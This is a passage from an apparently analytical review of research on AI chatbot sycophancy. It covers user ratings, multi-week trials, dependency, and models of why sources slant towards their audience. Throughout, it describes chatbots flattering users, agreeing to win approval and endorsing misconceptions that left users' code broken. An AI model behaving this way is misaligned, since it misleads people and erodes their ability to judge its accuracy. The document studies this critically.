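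The results for the more sycophantic chatbot fit the model less well. Under the formula, users who expect less slant should lag behind by the same amount however sycophantic the chatbot is, because their error is in what they expect. But with this chatbot, the two groups moved about 0.03 standard deviations closer together. These estimates are too imprecise to refute the model, but they don't support the idea that experience protects people from an unusually sycophantic chatbot.

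The comparison by frequency of use also concerns decisions, not ratings. Frequent users rated the chats as more useful and more enjoyable overall, but that probably reflects how much they like AI. If Conlon and Schwardmann are right about discounting, someone could notice a chatbot's sycophancy and keep rating it highly for months without being misled, because its advice is still usable once she corrects for the slant.

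### Whether users have a preferred level of agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already be close to users' "bliss point" for validation, the economists' term for the amount beyond which people would rather have no more. They think this could also explain why the 102 other models they tested showed no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

But their experiment compared only two levels of sycophancy. Ratings fell slightly from the default to the more sycophantic version, so they must peak somewhere below the more sycophantic level. The peak could be at the default, well below it, or at no sycophancy at all. Naveed and Fain tested a level below the default, and users liked their less agreeable "objective" persona less than the default. Together, the experiments suggest that approval rises up to about the default level and then flattens or dips. But the experiments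 covered different subjects, opinions about plastic bans and decisions about tax bills, and the objective persona's tone could account for part of the rise.

A better test would vary the amount of agreement over several levels in the same experiment. Yu and Rau (2026) did this in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, using written replies to workplace and personal conflicts. The five levels were critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic", which meant endorsing and glorifying everything the user thought. Around 1,000 participants read a series of conflicts, each with a reply, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 7. Trust and perceived competence both rose with validation up to a point and then fell.

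This is the most direct evidence for a preferred level, but the design may have exaggerated the fall. Participants also had to judge whether the chatbot was siding with them just to please them and whether its praise felt exaggerated, which could have made them suspicious of effusive replies. Replies at the top of the range were both more agreeable and more effusive, so people may have been rejecting the flattery rather than the agreement, as Sun and Wang's results suggest. Participants were also reading replies to someone else's conflict, and people might react differently to being told they were right about their own.

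The evidence that ratings rise with flattery is stronger than the evidence that they fall when there is too much of it. On five-point scales, Naveed and Fain's objective persona scored 0.64 points lower than their default chatbot for satisfaction, while Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot scored only 0.07 points lower than their default for usefulness. For chatbots that people might actually use, the evidence fits a rise that levels off better than a rise followed by a fall. The clear drop that Yu and Rau found may begin only when the praise becomes absurd.

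An average rating can also stay flat because users disagree. If half of them wanted more validation and half wanted less, adding some would leave the average unchanged. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an ongoing MIT project that adjusts flattering language and slanted answers separately to find the level that suits each user.

### Why advice on quarrels and help with decisions give different results

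Agreement raised every rating in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, while more sycophancy slightly lowered usefulness, enjoyment and reuse in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. The experiments measured different steps on the scale from disagreement to flattery, so these results need not contradict each other.

| Experiment | Less agreeable chatbot | More agreeable chatbot | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
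| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Blames the user | Takes the user's side | +0.46 for quality (1 to 7) |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective | Default | +0.64 for satisfaction (1 to 5) |
| Naveed and Fain | Default | Hard-sycophantic | −0.12 for satisfaction, not significant |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default | More sycophantic | −0.07 for usefulness (1 to 5) |

People rated an agreeable chatbot higher than one that criticised them or pushed back, but the same as or slightly lower than the default chatbot. The choice of comparison could explain this whole difference. Naveed and Fain found both patterns among people discussing the same topics, so the explanation doesn't require different topics or different kinds of user.

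The topic may still matter. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy could have stronger effects when people's identity is at stake, as in politics or conflicts between groups. Their participants were also less keen to consult the chatbot about moral decisions than about others, so they may have wanted something different from it for moral decisions. But people don't always prefer more validation than the default chatbot gives, even on personal topics. In Hall and Hart's experiment on relationship problems, participants found the default chatbot about as appealing as the validating one.

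The studies also differed in how much more flattering one chatbot was than the other. In the live quarrel experiment, the two were about as far apart as two polite chatbots can be. Conlon and Schwardmann's extra instruction made a much smaller difference. Research assistants who read a sample of the conversations rated the default chatbot 5.4 for flattery on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 is neither critical nor flattering, and the more sycophantic version about 6.1. The more sycophantic version was still more flattering than the chatbots users are likely to meet in practice, since it raised a larger share of supporting points than any of the 102 other models. But the study doesn't show how users would respond to much more flattery in these tasks.

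The experiments also differed in their incentives. Most of the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment involved real money, and several paid a bonus for getting close to the correct answer, while participants in the quarrel experiments earned nothing extra for judging the dispute well. Someone who could earn $3 for a good estimate has a reason to want the chatbot's few sentences to contain information rather than reassurance. This could make flattery less attractive in the decision tasks even before participants know the outcome, because they expect there to be one.

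Participants in the decision experiment also used both versions several times within about an hour, and they knew that chatbots might differ in style. A chatbot's reassurance may be less impressive when the previous chatbot offered facts. People in the quarrel experiments used only one chatbot and could compare it only with whatever they used at home.

The choice of comparison chatbot is the best supported of these explanations, because it accounts for results within a single study as well as between studies. The others are plausible, but no experiment here varied the topic, amount of flattery or payment while holding the rest constant. Adding a default chatbot to the quarrel experiment would be an easy way to find out how much is left for the other explanations to account for.

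## Repeating the conversations over weeks

The quarrel, opinion and decision experiments each took a single sitting, which is too short for people to tire of being told they are right. In two large trials, people returned to the same chatbot for weeks and rated it after every conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much the chatbot agreed with its users, and the sycophantic version kept its lead in the ratings for three weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how warm the chatbot was. People initially found the warm versions more engaging, but that lead shrank by more than half over four weeks.

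### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues analysed data from 1,364 American adults, drawn from a sample that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People in the chatbot groups had four conversations a week for three weeks, each lasting 7 to 20 turns.

All three chatbots used GPT-4o. The neutral version first wrote a reply without any instructions about which side to take. Because models tend to agree with users anyway, a second pass then removed any validation from the reply. The challenging version had the same instructions as the neutral one, plus a hidden earlier exchange in which the "user" had asked it to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning.

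For each session, participants picked one of 16 topics written by the researchers. Each topic involved something a person was considering or had already done that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. A chatbot that simply approves of such choices can do some damage, so its users had a reason to become dissatisfied with it. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was more focused on the user and less considerate of other people than the other two chatbots' advice.

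Participants still rated the sycophantic chatbot higher at the end of the twelve sessions. Over that time, they felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, while their other ratings, such as helpfulness, stayed flat or fell slightly.

This is the best evidence so far that people don't quickly tire of a chatbot that agrees with them. But the results are averages, so some users could have become fed up with it while others grew fonder of it.

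The researchers also asked participants every week how likely they were to take a personal problem to their chatbot rather than to someone close to them. Sycophancy shifted their answers 0.37 points towards the chatbot, a small effect (Cohen's d of 0.19). By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek advice from it as from friends and family. The effect was no larger among people with weak social networks or high prior trust in AI advice, so it doesn't seem to come from a few vulnerable users.

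The difference between the groups is easier to interpret than the change since the start, because the researchers asked about "an AI chatbot" in general before the trial and about the one the participant had been using afterwards. Someone might prefer a particular chatbot to chatbots in general after one good conversation, and then not change her mind over the next three weeks.

Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives. Their satisfaction averaged 5.51, compared with 5.70 in the comparison group. Their emotional well-being was no different from that of people who used the neutral or challenging chatbot.

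Two of the team's single-session experiments suggest why the lead lasted. In one, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support and for making them feel good about themselves, which are kinds of support people usually seek from close friends and family. In the other, 592 people named the person they would normally have asked for advice. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand them. If users are partly comparing the chatbot with their friends, repeated conversations alone won't remove its lead, because explaining things to friends doesn't get any easier.

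The sycophantic chatbot stands out less in the conversations than in the ratings. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined 95,405 messages from 1,015 of the trial's participants and counted requests for a judgement, an interpretation, a decision or a ready-made message to someone else. Such requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one, and the trend over time was the same for all three. People seem to ask for opinions more often from a chatbot that offers them, whether or not it takes their side. We don't know how often users followed the answers.

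### Choosing between three styles

Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people try all three chatbot styles. Each person described a situation they wanted advice on and had three turns with each chatbot, labelled only as Model A, B or C. They then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of people, compared with the third expected by chance. The order in which people tried the chatbots made no difference.

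People who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the rest to say it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who picked the challenging one to say it was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely than anyone else to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often cited its objectivity.

These reasons may affect how long the preference lasts. Someone who values a chatbot because she feels understood can accept that it was wrong about her sister and still feel understood. Her preference might survive a mistake that would make a user who came for advice reconsider.

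But 45.4% of people chose one of the other two styles, even though they were discussing their own problems and had just tried the flattering version. Participants chose after only three turns with each chatbot, even less experience than people had in most of the single-session experiments. The choice study shows who finds sycophancy attractive at first, and the three-week trial shows that it stays appealing on average to people who didn't choose it. Neither shows whether someone who picks the sycophantic chatbot on day one would pick it again in week three.

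### Four weeks of warmth

Kirk and colleagues worked with Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose internal workings researchers can modify. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to what they call relationship-seeking. Adding this direction made the model joke, express emotions, claim experiences of its own and take a personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They used five strengths, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with the unmodified model at 0.

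This kind of change is harder for users to undo than a prompt. In a simulated test, halfway through a conversation, a user asked the model to change its style. The modified model's warmth moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the warmth of models given their personality by a prompt moved by about four. In a long trial, a participant who is sick of compliments can get a prompted chatbot to stop by asking. Ibrahim and colleagues used prompts, but they checked samples of the conversations and found that the chatbots had behaved as intended.

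In the main trial, 1,996 British adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters and half discussed government policy. After each conversation, all participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was, from 0 to 100.

Averaged over the month, the two warm versions scored 7.4 points higher than the two cold ones for being engaging and 5.4 points higher for being likeable. Helpfulness scores were about the same, differing by 0.2 points. The warm versions' lead on being engaging shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 points in the twentieth.

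Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first, this comes to a fall of about 3 points and a rise of nearly 4. People tiring of the warmth therefore explains only about half of the change, and the rest came from people getting used to the cold versions. The fall was also small, at 3 points out of 100 in a month.

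Still, a developer who tested these chatbots only once would have seen a lead almost three times as large as the lead that remained after a month. Kirk and colleagues argue that preferences collected in single conversations, which developers typically use for training, overestimate how much people will like this behaviour later. Their data support this for ratings of how engaging a chatbot is. Helpfulness ratings would have been a better guide, because the warm versions had no initial advantage in helpfulness.

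The moderately warm version, at +0.5, was the most appealing, and the warmest was less appealing. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the most popular level. This fits the single-session results, in which making the default chatbot more flattering brought no gain.

The trial is a less direct test of sycophancy than the one by Ibrahim and colleagues. The warmer versions were also more sycophantic, with scores on a standard test rising from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of strengths. Participants might have tired of the agreement, the jokes or the made-up life stories. In the policy discussions, however, the chatbot always argued for the proposal, whatever the participant thought of it, so its warmth there was mostly in its manner.

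### Liking less and wanting more

Kirk and colleagues took the distinction between liking and wanting from research on addiction, in which people can keep craving something they no longer much enjoy. They measured liking with the ratings after each conversation, and wanting by asking people every Friday how sad they were that their conversations had finished for the week.

The warm versions became less engaging, but sadness about the end of the conversations increased by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster for the warm ones. The regression estimates imply that the gap in sadness between the warm and cold versions widened by only about 3 points over the month.

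Most of the increase in sadness also came in the final week. In earlier weeks, "finished this week" meant that the conversations would resume on Monday, but in the final week it meant that they had ended for good. The increase might show growing attachment, or participants might have been sadder because the conversations were ending permanently.

The researchers then looked at each participant's trend. Liking and wanting both increased for 45.2% of participants and both decreased for 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the chatbot more but want it less. The remaining 23.0% came to like it less but want it more, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency.

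That figure includes people who used the cold versions. For roughly every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more fell into this group. The effect was about one in 11 when comparing emotional conversations with a warm chatbot to policy conversations with a cold one. The classification also depends only on the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell slightly counts the same as someone whose liking fell a lot.

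After a month, people who had used a warm version were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future than people who had used a cold one. In a parallel trial with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later. A user's ratings can therefore fall slightly while her interest in using such chatbots grows, so a developer who saw only the ratings could wrongly expect her to stop using them.

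At the end of the study, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to their chatbot. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took participants' own time. About 44% did so, but the warm versions did not draw significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones. The moderately warm version drew the most, and the coldest also drew a surprising number. The evidence for wanting is therefore stronger in what participants said than in how they chose to spend their time.

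### Why one lead lasted and the other shrank

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Agreement | Warmth |
| Compared with | Neutral and challenging chatbots | Cold chatbots |
| Conversations | 12 in three weeks | 20 in four weeks |
| Topics | Personal dilemmas | Personal matters or policy |
| Lead in ratings | Lasted | Fell from 11 to 4 points (engaging) |
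| Feeling understood | Rose | Fell |

The length of the trials could explain part of the difference. At the rate their lead shrank, the warm versions would still have been about 7 points ahead at the twelfth conversation. If Kirk and colleagues had stopped there, they would have seen little more than half of the decline. The sycophantic chatbot might have started to lose its lead in a fourth or fifth week.

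The two studies also used different comparison chatbots. About half of the narrowing in the warmth trial came from people getting used to a chatbot the researchers had deliberately made cold. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their chatbots the same instructions about tone, so their participants had less coldness to get used to.

People may also tire of warmth sooner than of agreement. A chatbot's jokes and expressions of interest soon become familiar, but each time it agrees, it is responding to a new problem. Someone who has heard "great question" forty times can still want to be told she was right to leave a party early. This explanation seems plausible for generic praise as well as jokes, but no trial has varied agreement and compliments separately over several weeks.

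The opposite trends in feeling understood are harder to explain. Kirk and colleagues asked participants weekly how understood and how connected they felt, and combined the answers into one score. This score fell by 1.7 points a week for all versions, and faster for the warm ones. Half of the participants discussed policy with a chatbot that argued a fixed position, which probably didn't help them feel understood, but that alone wouldn't explain the faster decline for the warm versions.

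Smaller studies don't settle the matter. *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot*

 compared two counselling styles over two sessions. One chatbot supported people's own reasons for quitting and the other confronted them. In the smoking study, engagement dropped mainly among people who used the confrontational chatbot, whereas the cold versions in the warmth trial had grown on their users. People may get used to a chatbot that is curt more easily than to one that tells them off.

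*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of an exercise coach over six weeks. Participants often rated the version without empathy as more engaging and useful, but their intention to follow the coach's advice grew faster with the most empathetic version. The study had only 13 participants, who struggled to tell the versions apart, so it only weakly suggests that ratings and reliance can diverge over time.

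Other studies found a decline but did not include a less flattering chatbot for comparison, so they can't show whether people tired of flattery or of chatbots in general. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis in which people became less attracted to a chatbot as a social partner over seven short conversations in three weeks. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), each conversation relieved loneliness slightly less as the week went on, but participants were also starting each day less lonely, so they had less loneliness to relieve.

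### What paying people to return hides

Participants in both trials had a financial reason to keep coming back. Ibrahim and colleagues paid a median of $12 an hour, plus a $10 bonus for completing all twelve sessions. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing weeks, and 91.2% of those who started stayed to the end.

Paying participants is an advantage when studying whether people tire of flattery. A user who finds an app cloying deletes it and stops giving ratings, but a paid participant stays and gives it a lower rating. The sycophantic chatbot's lasting lead is more convincing because many people who might otherwise have left kept giving ratings.

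Some participants did leave, including 15.7% of chatbot users in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. If those who left the sycophantic chatbot would have rated it a full point lower than those who stayed, while those who left the neutral one would have rated it the same as those who stayed, the sycophantic chatbot's final lead would look about 0.16 points too large. The researchers' statistical method estimates missing ratings from the ones people had already given. This helps if leavers had already given low ratings, but not if they quit over a final conversation that they never rated.

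Paying participants to return is a serious problem for studies of whether people come back. Whether flattery attracts users or drives them away, paying everyone hides the effect by shrinking the difference in return rates between the chatbots towards zero.

Trials can inflate how much people use a program. In *Is there a trial bias impacting user engagement with unguided e-mental health*, Baumel, Edan and Kane (2019) compared published studies of online mental health programs with data on everyday use of the same programs. The median rate of use was 4.06 times higher than everyday use in studies that recruited participants and assessed them before and after. In three papers on people who had used the programs without such procedures, the figures roughly matched everyday use, so the comparison seems sound. The increase reflects recruitment, human contact and questionnaires as well as any payment,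 and it may not apply to chatbots, but it is a good reason not to treat completed sessions as a sign of loyalty.

Study requirements can also reduce differences in how much time people spend with a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) required 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, with little change over the four weeks. Users of an emotionally expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes, compared with 5.56 for a neutral voice. The extra 36 seconds may reflect a real preference, but most of the minutes people spent were required by the study.

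Trials also assign people a chatbot, while real users usually choose their own. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. If the same holds for styles of chatbot, these trials underestimate how much people who seek out a flattering chatbot will like it.

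Talking to the AI also made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had originally asked for a human. In a 28-day trial with 981 people, apparently the same one that Fang and colleagues describe, Shi and colleagues found that daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the topics were personal. People's growing desire for a chatbot's advice may therefore come partly from discussing personal matters with any chatbot, sycophantic or not. Ibrahim and colleagues compared groups that all discussed such matters, so their 0.37-point difference measures the additional effect of sycophancy.

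A trial could avoid much of this by paying people to complete the surveys and letting them use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked. It would lose some ratings from people who stopped using the chatbot, but researchers could see who had stopped.

### Twelve immediate ratings

Participants in both trials rated each conversation as soon as it ended, and nobody asked them in later weeks what they thought of the earlier advice. The trials are therefore good tests of whether people tire of a chatbot, but they provide little evidence about whether people change their minds about what it told them.

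Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants whether they had acted on the advice, but didn't tell them whether it had been good. Some participants must have found out for themselves. Within three weeks, someone could come to regret neglecting sleep, but probably not ending a friendship. The sycophantic chatbot was therefore unlikely to lose ratings for being wrong, and its lasting lead is probably larger than it would be among users who knew how its advice turned out.

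The chatbots in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues also had no memory of earlier sessions. A user who wanted to complain about last week's advice had to explain the situation again, which made it easier to move on to the next topic. This too would have protected the sycophantic chatbot from complaints. But a chatbot with a memory can tailor its flattery, and the researchers cite evidence that personalisation makes models more sycophantic.

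Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of memory by giving half of their chatbots summaries of previous conversations. Participants rated how well the chatbot remembered them at 83.6 out of 100 with the summaries and 33.0 without, but memory had no effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot. The lack of memory is therefore probably a minor problem for measuring whether people tire of a chatbot, though it could matter more once users have a mistake to remind the chatbot of.

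How much the short duration matters depends on how quickly novelty wears off. In *Connect With Me*, a two-week study of regular chatbot use, daily time with the chatbot fell from 18.5 minutes on the first day to around 10 by the third, then changed little, ending at 8.5 on the last day. If ratings follow the same pattern, three weeks is more than enough for the novelty to fade. Researchers who study robots are less confident. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* followed people through ten sessions over five weeks and still couldn't rule out that they were in a "honeymoon period", because nobody has established how long one lasts.

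The warm chatbots' lead was still shrinking when the trial ended. If it had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 11 more conversations, or just over two working weeks. It might equally have levelled off at 3 or 4 points. A trial of two or three months could show which of these happens, and whether the sycophantic chatbot's lead is permanent or fades more slowly.

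## Checking whether users could notice the errors

Throughout the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users rated the sycophantic chatbot higher, but they might still change their minds if they found out where its advice had been wrong. Experience can correct a user's trust only if the error becomes visible, she sees it soon enough to connect it with the advice, and she can trace it to the chatbot. Otherwise, she may keep rating the chatbot highly after a serious mistake. Common uses of chatbots differ a lot in how well they meet these conditions.

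| Use | Is the error visible? | How soon? | Can the user trace it to the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that fails | Yes, the program crashes | Seconds | Usually |
| A medical claim | Only if she looks it up or her health changes | Minutes to years | Rarely, since many complaints clear up anyway |
| A quarrel with a friend | Partly, in how the friend reacts | Days or weeks | Rarely, since the friend can take the blame |
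| A career choice | Hardly, since she never sees the other career | Years | Almost never |

Code is the easiest case, but only when it crashes. Code that runs and calculates the wrong thing can go unnoticed for months.

Users can have trouble recognizing bad advice about a quarrel, even when they see its result quickly. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that he owes his friend no apology and that the friend is being unreasonable. If the friend stops calling, the man will notice within days, but he may take the silence as proof that the chatbot was right and trust it more.

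### Judging a chatbot by one's own beliefs

People who never learn the correct answer still form an opinion of how accurate an adviser is. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) studied how in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*. Participants saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second, judged which held more, heard a virtual adviser's opinion and could then revise their answer. In the first experiment, half of the 46 participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback.

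Even without feedback, participants could tell better advisers from worse ones. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people use their own confidence in place of feedback. The more confident they are in an answer, the more they count disagreement against the adviser. This works reasonably well as long as the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to their own. When the mistakes were correlated, people without feedback misjudged the advisers in predictable ways. A chatbot that always agrees with the user is the extreme case, because it is wrong exactly when the user is.

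In an invented example, a user answers questions with two options, such as whether a clause in a contract is enforceable. She is right 60% of the time but feels 90% sure of every answer. She asks two chatbots the same questions and never learns the correct answers. She thinks a chatbot has a 90% chance of being right when it agrees with her and a 10% chance when it disagrees.

One chatbot always agrees with her, so it looks 90% accurate.

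The other works independently and is right 80% of the time. It agrees with her when both are right (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48) and when both are wrong (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08), which adds up to 56% of questions. It disagrees on the remaining 44%. Its accuracy in her eyes is therefore

0.56 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 0.1 = 0.548, or about 55%.

To the user, the more accurate chatbot seems to do little better than chance. If someone then shows her the correct answers, the ranking reverses, with the agreeable chatbot scoring 60%, the same as she does, and the independent one scoring 80%.

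Over 100 questions, the independent chatbot contradicts her 44 times and is right 32 of those times. Those 32 answers are its most useful, but they lower her opinion of it. Even a chatbot that was never wrong would hardly do better, because it would look 58% accurate to her.

The example assumes that the independent chatbot's mistakes are unrelated to hers, that she is equally sure of every answer, and that contradicting her never makes her less sure. Real users are surer of some answers than others, and a good explanation can change their minds, which would help the independent chatbot. Her overconfidence widens the gap, but the agreeable chatbot would look better even without it. If she were only 60% sure of each answer, which would be realistic, the gap would be 60% to 51%.

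She also never wonders why one chatbot always agrees with her, because a short run of agreement seems normal to her. She believes she is right 90% of the time, so she would expect a perfect adviser to agree with her on ten questions in a row about 35% of the time. If she knew that she was right only 60% of the time, she would put that chance at 0.6%.

Longer experience with a source doesn't necessarily correct misplaced trust in it. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model people who judge news sources by their own reasoning and never observe the truth. Their reasoning is slightly biased, but they believe it isn't. They come to trust like-minded sources too much, and the mistake persists however many reports they see.

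The mistake can be largest among people who know least. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone's hunches about a topic have a 0.2 correlation with the truth. Even a perfect source would then correlate only 0.2 with her hunches, so she has to treat a correlation of 0.1 as a sign that a source is fairly good. A worthless source could reach 0.1 just by sharing a small bias with her. The model is about politics, but people often consult chatbots on subjects where their own hunches are weak.

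### Why sources slant towards their audience

If people judge a source's accuracy by whether it agrees with them, a source that wants to seem accurate has a reason to agree. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2006) models this incentive for news outlets. Readers in the model want only the truth and take no pleasure in hearing that they are right. They can't observe an outlet's quality, but they know that a low-quality outlet makes more errors. If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely reasonably concludes that the newspaper is probably unreliable.

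Suppose readers are 70% sure that a claim is true. An excellent outlet always knows the answer, so readers expect it to confirm the claim 70% of the time. An ordinary outlet has information that is right 80% of the time. If it reported honestly, readers would expect it to confirm the claim only 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) and contradict it 38% of the time. To look like an excellent outlet, it has to confirm the claim 70% of the time, which means reversing about a fifth of its contrary findings (8 out of 38).

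An outlet that reverses its findings to please readers risks exposure if they later learn the truth. In the model, the outlet reports honestly when readers are likely enough to get this feedback. Otherwise, it slants its reports more as feedback becomes less likely and as readers' prior beliefs get stronger.

Gentzkow and Shapiro note that weather forecasts, which people can check the next day, show little bias. They also looked at the football predictions of *New York Times* sports editors from 1994 to 2000, since readers presumably wanted to hear that New York would win. Relative to the betting odds, the editors picked the Giants more often than the average team and the Jets less often. These comparisons fit the model, though weather and football differ from politics in other ways besides the speed of feedback.

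Applied to chatbots, the model implies that users may give high ratings because they mistake agreement for accuracy, even if they don't enjoy flattery. Such users should change their ratings once they see the correct answers, unlike those who like the chatbot because it makes them feel understood. Users usually give a thumbs-up before learning whether the answer was right, which is when the model predicts the most slant.

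In the model, competition also provides feedback, because a rival can expose a false report. This may work less well with chatbots, because a second chatbot may also agree with a user who asks it the same leading question. When Conlon and Schwardmann told 102 language models which way a user was leaning, every one raised more points for that leaning than against it, averaged over 30 decisions.

Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that the argument depends on the kind of question. Gentzkow and Shapiro's outlets choose between two possible answers. When the answer is an estimate, such as how much a diet helps, an unreliable model has little evidence, so its honest estimates stay close to what the user already thinks. An estimate far from the user's view therefore looks like a sign of reliability. A company that wants its model to look reliable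 would make it exaggerate how far its estimates are from the user's view, which is the opposite of sycophancy. If users check every answer equally often, this exaggeration shrinks but never disappears.

In their model, sycophancy appears when users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than answers they expected. The company then gains by moving answers towards the user's opinion, where they are less likely to be checked, even though nobody rewards agreement itself. More checking may therefore do little good if users check the wrong answers. In the case of the medical claim, someone who looks up only what surprises her will miss the chatbot's mistakes that agree with her opinion.

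This is a theory about what a company would do if it chose its model's behaviour to protect its reputation. Cheng and Reshidi assume users' checking habits rather than measure them. Still, checking surprising answers first is a natural habit, and it hides the errors that sycophancy produces.

### Confidence without discovery

A chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* with a puzzle from 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Most people think of something like "even numbers going up by two", but the rule was only that all three numbers were even.

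If a chatbot responds to that guess with 8-10-12, the example is correct, but it fits both the user's rule and the true one, so it can't show her that hers is too narrow, as an example like 2-8-14 could. Seeing 8-10-12 still makes her more confident if she assumes that the chatbot picked it at random from everything that fits the true rule.

A simple count shows how strong this effect could be. Using the even numbers from 2 to 20, only eight sequences fit the narrow rule of going up by two, while 1,000 fit the true rule, which allows any three even numbers in any order, with repeats. A random draw would therefore produce 8-10-12 with a chance of 1 in 8 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the true one. After seeing that sequence, a perfectly logical user who had thought both rules equally likely would consider the narrow one 125 times as likely as the true one. Her reasoning would be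 sound, but she would be misled because she didn't know the chatbot had chosen the example to suit her guess.

Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that when a chatbot draws its examples from the rule a user proposes, each user grows more confident in their own guess, but users on average get no closer to the truth.

They then gave 557 people three rounds of the puzzle with one of five chatbots based on GPT-5.1. After each sequence, participants stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100.

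| Chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default, no instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The fifth chatbot had instructions to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but none about which examples to give. Of the participants who used it, 11.8% found the rule, so they did no worse than those who used the default chatbot. The choice of examples seems to matter more than the praise.

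The comparison between the default chatbot and random examples is clear, but the others are weaker. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting examples could be chance, and the gap between the default and the contradicting chatbot is only just significant. Confidence rose by only about five points out of 100 with the default chatbot. The larger effect is that its users didn't lose confidence when they should have. Most people who saw random examples failed too, but many of them learned that their guess was wrong.

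Participants didn't rate the chatbots, so the experiment can't show which one they preferred. But 16.1% of those who saw random examples gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples confirmed their guess. Nobody recorded why they stopped. If they quit out of frustration, a developer who collected ratings only from people who finished would underrepresent users who had just discovered they were wrong.

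In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used the default chatbot, which was sycophantic, made more accurate decisions in tasks with a correct answer than people who had no chatbot, by 0.12 standard deviations. This is compatible with the findings of Batista and Griffiths, who compared chatbots only with each other, because a slanted source can be worse than an unbiased one and still better than none. A user who compares the chatbot with having no help may therefore be right to give it a good rating, even though she would have done better with a less agreeable one.

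### Misleading help that novices rated just as highly

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which users could see their results within minutes, whereas nothing that happened in the puzzle could have revealed the chatbot's errors. The researchers asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two programs that trained models, one to predict people's income and the other to predict the quality of wine. Each program contained four planted errors. Participants had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other.

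Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the misconceptions in the participant's question. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to support the participant's ideas anyway. The other had no extra instructions and usually corrected the misconceptions. When a question contained no misconception, the two gave answers of similar quality.

Participants achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They brought misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to a similar degree. But they followed unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the other.

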